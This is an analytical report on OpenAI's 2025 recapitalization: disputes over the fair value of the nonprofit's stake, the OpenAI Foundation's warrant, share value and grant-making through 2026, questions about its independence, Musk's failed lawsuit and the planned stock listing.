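Public Citizen's estimates rose with OpenAI's valuation, but they did not all measure the same thing. In September 2024 it valued the nonprofit's assets at "well north of $30 billion", and it repeated the figure that December. The $30 billion was 20% of OpenAI's $150 billion valuation, the low end of the 20 to 30% that Public Citizen said buyers normally pay for control. Compensation for the profit caps would be added to that. In May 2025 Public Citizen said, without showing a calculation, that fair value for a full separation "probably now approaches $100 billion".

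By September the nonprofit was going to keep control, so the payment only had to cover its claim on profits above the caps. OpenAI's lawyers had made this point in May, when they rejected a valuation based on "a change of control that will not occur". On that basis, $100 billion looks generous compared with Public Citizen's earlier figures. But OpenAI's valuation had also risen to $500 billion, and Weissman said the nonprofit should get at least the difference between that and what OpenAI would be worth if the caps stayed.

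If, for illustration, OpenAI would be worth $380 billion with the caps, removing them would add $120 billion, and a $100 billion stake would be $20 billion too small. If it would be worth $420 billion with the caps, removing them would add $80 billion, and the stake would be more than enough. Nobody could observe OpenAI's actual value with the caps, because recent investors had bought in expecting them to be removed.

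The difference that Weissman called a minimum is closer to the most investors would pay. If the nonprofit received all of it, they would gain nothing from removing the caps and would have little reason to agree. The nonprofit's minimum should be the value of what it was giving up.

A rough comparison is possible using the 2023 caps, under which the nonprofit's larger claim began after $275 billion of payouts:

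| Total OpenAI pays out over its life | Nonprofit's old claim | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $6 billion at most | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $31 billion | $78 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI pays out less than about $363 billion, and worse if it pays out more. Four annual 20% rises in Microsoft's largest cap would lift that break-even point to about $450 billion. The table leaves out newer investors, who would raise the break-even point further, and the warrant, which would reduce the nonprofit's loss in the best outcomes by an amount OpenAI did not disclose in October. So the nonprofit exchanged a claim on enormous success for a safer claim on ordinary success, and whether that was fair depends mostly on how likely enormous success was.

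Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it fairly likely that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. The nonprofit received about $130 billion of shares, so a $250 billion loss would mean its old claim was worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. A $500 billion loss would require a much higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion he mentions for a stock-market listing. He left the full calculation to others. He may still be right that the nonprofit lost value, because most of the money OpenAI could ever make is in outcomes where the old claim would have been worth more than the new shares.

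OpenAI's best reply is that a large share of a company that cannot raise money may be worth less than a smaller share of one that can. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on old ones. That would have preserved more of the nonprofit's claim, but existing investors had bargaining power because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and SoftBank had made much of its investment conditional on replacing the caps.

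The nonprofit got more than early reports had suggested. Not For Private Gain calculated that the $30 billion stake reported in January 2025 would have been 9 to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. Lovely attributed the larger dollar figure to the sharp rise in OpenAI's valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage stake also rose.

The coalition was not satisfied. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the coalition had consistently asked for "a fair and independent valuation". In July 2026, coalition members Aguilar and Bracy wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that "no independent appraiser confirmed" that the nonprofit had received fair value.

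Moelis, an independent firm, examined the deal for Delaware, so that claim is too strong if it means that no independent firm did. Jennings had made fair financial treatment one of her aims, so Moelis presumably did not tell her that the terms were plainly unfair. But Moelis was advising her on whether to object, which is different from publishing an appraisal, and Delaware's announcement includes neither Moelis's conclusion nor a valuation.

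California's decision is weaker support. According to the memorandum, Bonta relied "solely" on what OpenAI and its advisers had told his office, including OpenAI's representation that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI had promised that independent financial advisers would support the stake, but the memorandum includes neither their names nor a valuation. Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that a full assessment was impossible until OpenAI disclosed the current caps and the terms of the warrant.

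Aguilar and Bracy warned that a court or another regulator could still require OpenAI to transfer more equity. They also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but did not say what it concerned.

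## The stake and the giving, October 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025) valued this stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By the end of 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States by assets, but it had approved grants worth less than 1% of what it owned.

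### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, which Taylor described only as additional ownership if the company reached "a valuation milestone". According to OpenAI's account of its structure, the Foundation gets more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI started at $500 billion and issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Because the condition depends on the price per share, increasing the number of shares by a fifth would raise the required value to more than $6 trillion.

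The first indication of the warrant's size came from the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025, which the New York Times obtained and reported on 1 December 2026. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation ended 2025 with about $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. These rights are presumably the warrant, since a Chinese report of the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), uses that word for them.

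The warrant, valued at $26.8 billion, must cover at least that much stock at year-end prices, because a conditional right to a share cannot be worth more than the share itself. That is about 5% of the company if the Foundation's $140.2 billion in ordinary shares was still a 26% stake. The warrant could cover much more, since the Foundation gets nothing from it if the share price falls short of the required level. It strengthens OpenAI's side of the dispute over fair value by adding about a fifth to the value of the Foundation's stake. But the $26.8 billion figure comes from the Foundation's own filing and depends on assumptions about OpenAI's share price in 2040.

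### The value of the stake

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $167 billion, almost 12,000 times as much. That comparison exaggerates its gain because the $14 million left out its existing claim on profits above the caps, which might have been worth tens of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's valuation kept rising in 2026, reaching $852 billion by March. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that a stock-market listing could value the company at up to $1 trillion.

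| Date | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's shares, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion |
| December 2025 | about $539 billion, if the stake was 26% | $140.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $222 billion at most |
| Possible listing | $1 trillion | $260 billion at most |

The figures of $222 billion and $260 billion are upper limits because they assume that new shares have not diluted the Foundation's 26%. If, for example, $100 billion of the $852 billion was new investment, the Foundation's stake would have dropped to about 23%, worth $196 billion, which is still about 50% more than in October 2025.

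The actual dilution is harder to establish. Aguilar and Bracy still put the stake at 26% in July 2026. In December the New York Times also used 26%, but attributed it to OpenAI's October 2025 statement.

The value could also fall. OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, investors were paying about 17 times that revenue, which makes sense only if they expect fast growth.

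### Turning shares into money

Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, which were unlikely to pay dividends in 2026 because OpenAI was still losing money. Borrowing against the shares would let the Foundation keep them, but unlisted shares are poor security and lenders usually want more security if the price falls, so the remaining way to raise cash is to sell shares.

Aguilar and Bracy say the Foundation may sell its equity at any time and still control the company. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, control depends on the separate Class N shares. But selling ordinary shares would make control less secure, because a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove PBC directors. If the Foundation sold half its ordinary shares to the other shareholders, they would need about 77% of their votes to remove a director, down from about 90%.

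The Foundation would also have to find buyers for its shares. The $25 billion it has promised to give away is nearly four times the value of the shares OpenAI's employees sold in October 2025. A stock market listing would make selling easier, since the Foundation could sell a little at a time at a public price. It would probably have to wait, because the banks that manage a listing usually bar existing shareholders from selling for about six months afterward. Investors might also take heavy selling by the controlling shareholder as a bad sign.

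EyesOnOpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify in case the AI boom ends badly, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. This is ordinary advice for a charity with nearly everything in one company, but shares sold in October 2025 would have missed the rise in OpenAI's valuation to $852 billion. Gradual sales would be a reasonable compromise, and the Foundation will need to sell some shares anyway to pay out $25 billion. The $14 million it had in early 2025 could not have covered its 2026 grants, and Taylor's announcement of those grants did not explain where the cash would come from.

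### The grants

In October 2025 Taylor committed the Foundation to spending $25 billion on health and "AI resilience". The health money would pay for scientists and open datasets. He used "AI resilience" to mean technical protection against AI's risks, comparable to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. He set no deadline, and OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timetable.

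The Foundation's first grants were much smaller. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million from the People-First AI Fund to 208 community groups, out of nearly 3,000 that had applied. In all of 2025 it gave about $41 million, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets, up from $7.5 million in 2024. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the December grants "embarrassingly small", but the Foundation had owned its shares for only two months and had few staff who could judge applications for larger sums.

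The OpenAI Foundation hired staff in 2026. In March, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the next year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, would run the life sciences program. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would run AI resilience. The board was still looking for an executive director.

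These are the main sums the Foundation has announced:

| Announced | Program | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | People-First AI Fund | $40.5 million | 208 community groups |
| Spring 2026 | People-First AI Fund, second round | $9.5 million | Health groups and a journalism institute |
| April 2026 | AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | Research on the disease |
| Mid-2026 | AI Resilience | over $130 million | Not named; grants still being finalized |
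| September 2026 | Public Data for Health | over $125 million | Nonprofits and universities |
| October 2026 | People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits |

The health-data program has the most detailed public plan. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that AI can make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new observations, but that biology needs more data. They also argue that no single institution has enough reason to pay for data everyone can use. One recipient, OpenADMET, will build datasets for predicting how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies normally keep private. The University of North Carolina will measure which targets on tumor cells a personalized cancer vaccine could attack. All three projects would produce data that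 rival companies and researchers could use, so they are better evidence of a charitable purpose than grants that mainly spread the use of chatbots.

The community grants are closer to OpenAI's business, because they help local organizations adopt AI. The second round of the original fund, described in OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, supported groups such as Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for existing drugs, and Dollar For, which helps patients get medical bills forgiven. It also supported a center inside Boston Children's Hospital, a kind of applicant the fund's open call had excluded. For 2026, the Foundation chose support services, the arts and local journalism as its new priorities. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), it promises that recipients can choose any company's AI tools, or none.

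By December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网 and 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. If approvals count toward Taylor's target, the Foundation met it early. The 2026 sums in the table total only about $415 million. The rest presumably includes the jobs program, the work on civil society and small farms listed on the OpenAI Foundation's home page, and grants approved but not announced.

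US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. The Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months, about 0.6% of its 2025 year-end assets. At that pace, it would need almost 17 years to approve $25 billion. Giving will probably speed up as the staff grows, but no law or published schedule requires it to.

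### Money for AI safety research

The AI Resilience program now includes safety research, which was not among the areas of the first People-First AI Fund. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical systems from cyberattacks, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety covers alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team expected AI's benefits to depend mainly on solving alignment, and that he now sees it as part of a larger problem. Under model safety, he wants to support independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy models safely, and alignment science.

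Zaremba did not say how the program's $130 million would be divided among the four areas. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, roughly 3% of the $1 billion the Foundation approved in 2026. The full $130 million is less than 0.1% of the Foundation's assets. Zaremba said the Foundation would soon announce the recipients, but in autumn 2026 its home page still linked to his essay as the program's latest news. Outsiders therefore had little way to judge whether the money was reaching people who might find fault with OpenAI's models.

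The Foundation is an awkward funder for evaluators, because one who found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model could lower the share price and with it the Foundation's wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that critics had already complained about a $2 million OpenAI program for research on AI's harms, which some called "grantwashing". They feared that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent work. Long grants that the Foundation could not withdraw would reduce that danger.

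### Independence from the company

Nonprofit leaders had the same worry about the Foundation as a whole. Aguilar asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Bracy called it a "glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spent. Some observers compared it to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Critics answered that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

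OpenAI replies that the Foundation will have more to give if the company does well. That is true, but it does not answer the critics' question of who decides where the money goes. Three of the five senior staff whom Taylor named in March had worked at OpenAI. But the Foundation also gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of religious and community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. PICO's director said the grant came with no special limits on advocacy and that the group would stay in the coalition. One grant cannot prove independence, but a company trying to buy off or punish its critics would probably have attached conditions or turned PICO down.

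The OpenAI Foundation met its deadline for slightly reducing the overlap between its board and the PBC's. The Delaware Department of Justice had given it a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, did not serve on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who will attend PBC board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

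Christiano also joined the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's center for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters. He is a much stronger choice than the condition required, since a second director with no knowledge of AI would have satisfied it. But Taylor still chairs both boards, and two directors cannot outvote the rest. Their influence will probably come from the committee, which can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions the two states obtained and calls one of them the most important: the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. Christiano's appointment makes it more likely that someone will insist on that rule.

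### Musk's trial, the planned listing and the regulators

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the arrangement. He sought $150 billion for charity, Altman's removal and an end to the for-profit structure. Ending that structure would presumably have left the Foundation without its new shares. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

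The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust with Musk's donations or breached one. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal. An appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. The verdict concerned only when Musk sued, so it gives OpenAI little protection if a state attorney general brings a similar claim.

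California may still be examining OpenAI's conduct. Bonta's office confirmed an investigation to EyesOnOpenAI in response to a public records request. It could be anything from routine checks on the October 2025 conditions to an inquiry into a suspected breach.

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock-market listing. It had not chosen a date and said "it may be a while", according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). OpenAI still appeared to be private in December. The New York Times wrote then that the Foundation's stake had "almost certainly increased" during the year, whereas a public share price would have shown whether it had.

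EyesOnOpenAI asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its structure. Aguilar and Bracy argue that investors may not realize they are buying into a company controlled by a charity, which must put its mission above the share price. They also object to SEC proposals that would require less disclosure from the most valuable companies. Their warning seems to conflict with Weissman's view that the nonprofit's control is illusory, since control that nobody uses would cost investors nothing. Both could be right if the present board doesn't use its powers but a later board does, or a court intervenes.

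A listing would also show how much of OpenAI the Foundation still owns, because the published filing must name every shareholder with more than 5% and give the size of each holding. Companies can keep their draft filings private at first, but must publish them at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares to investors.
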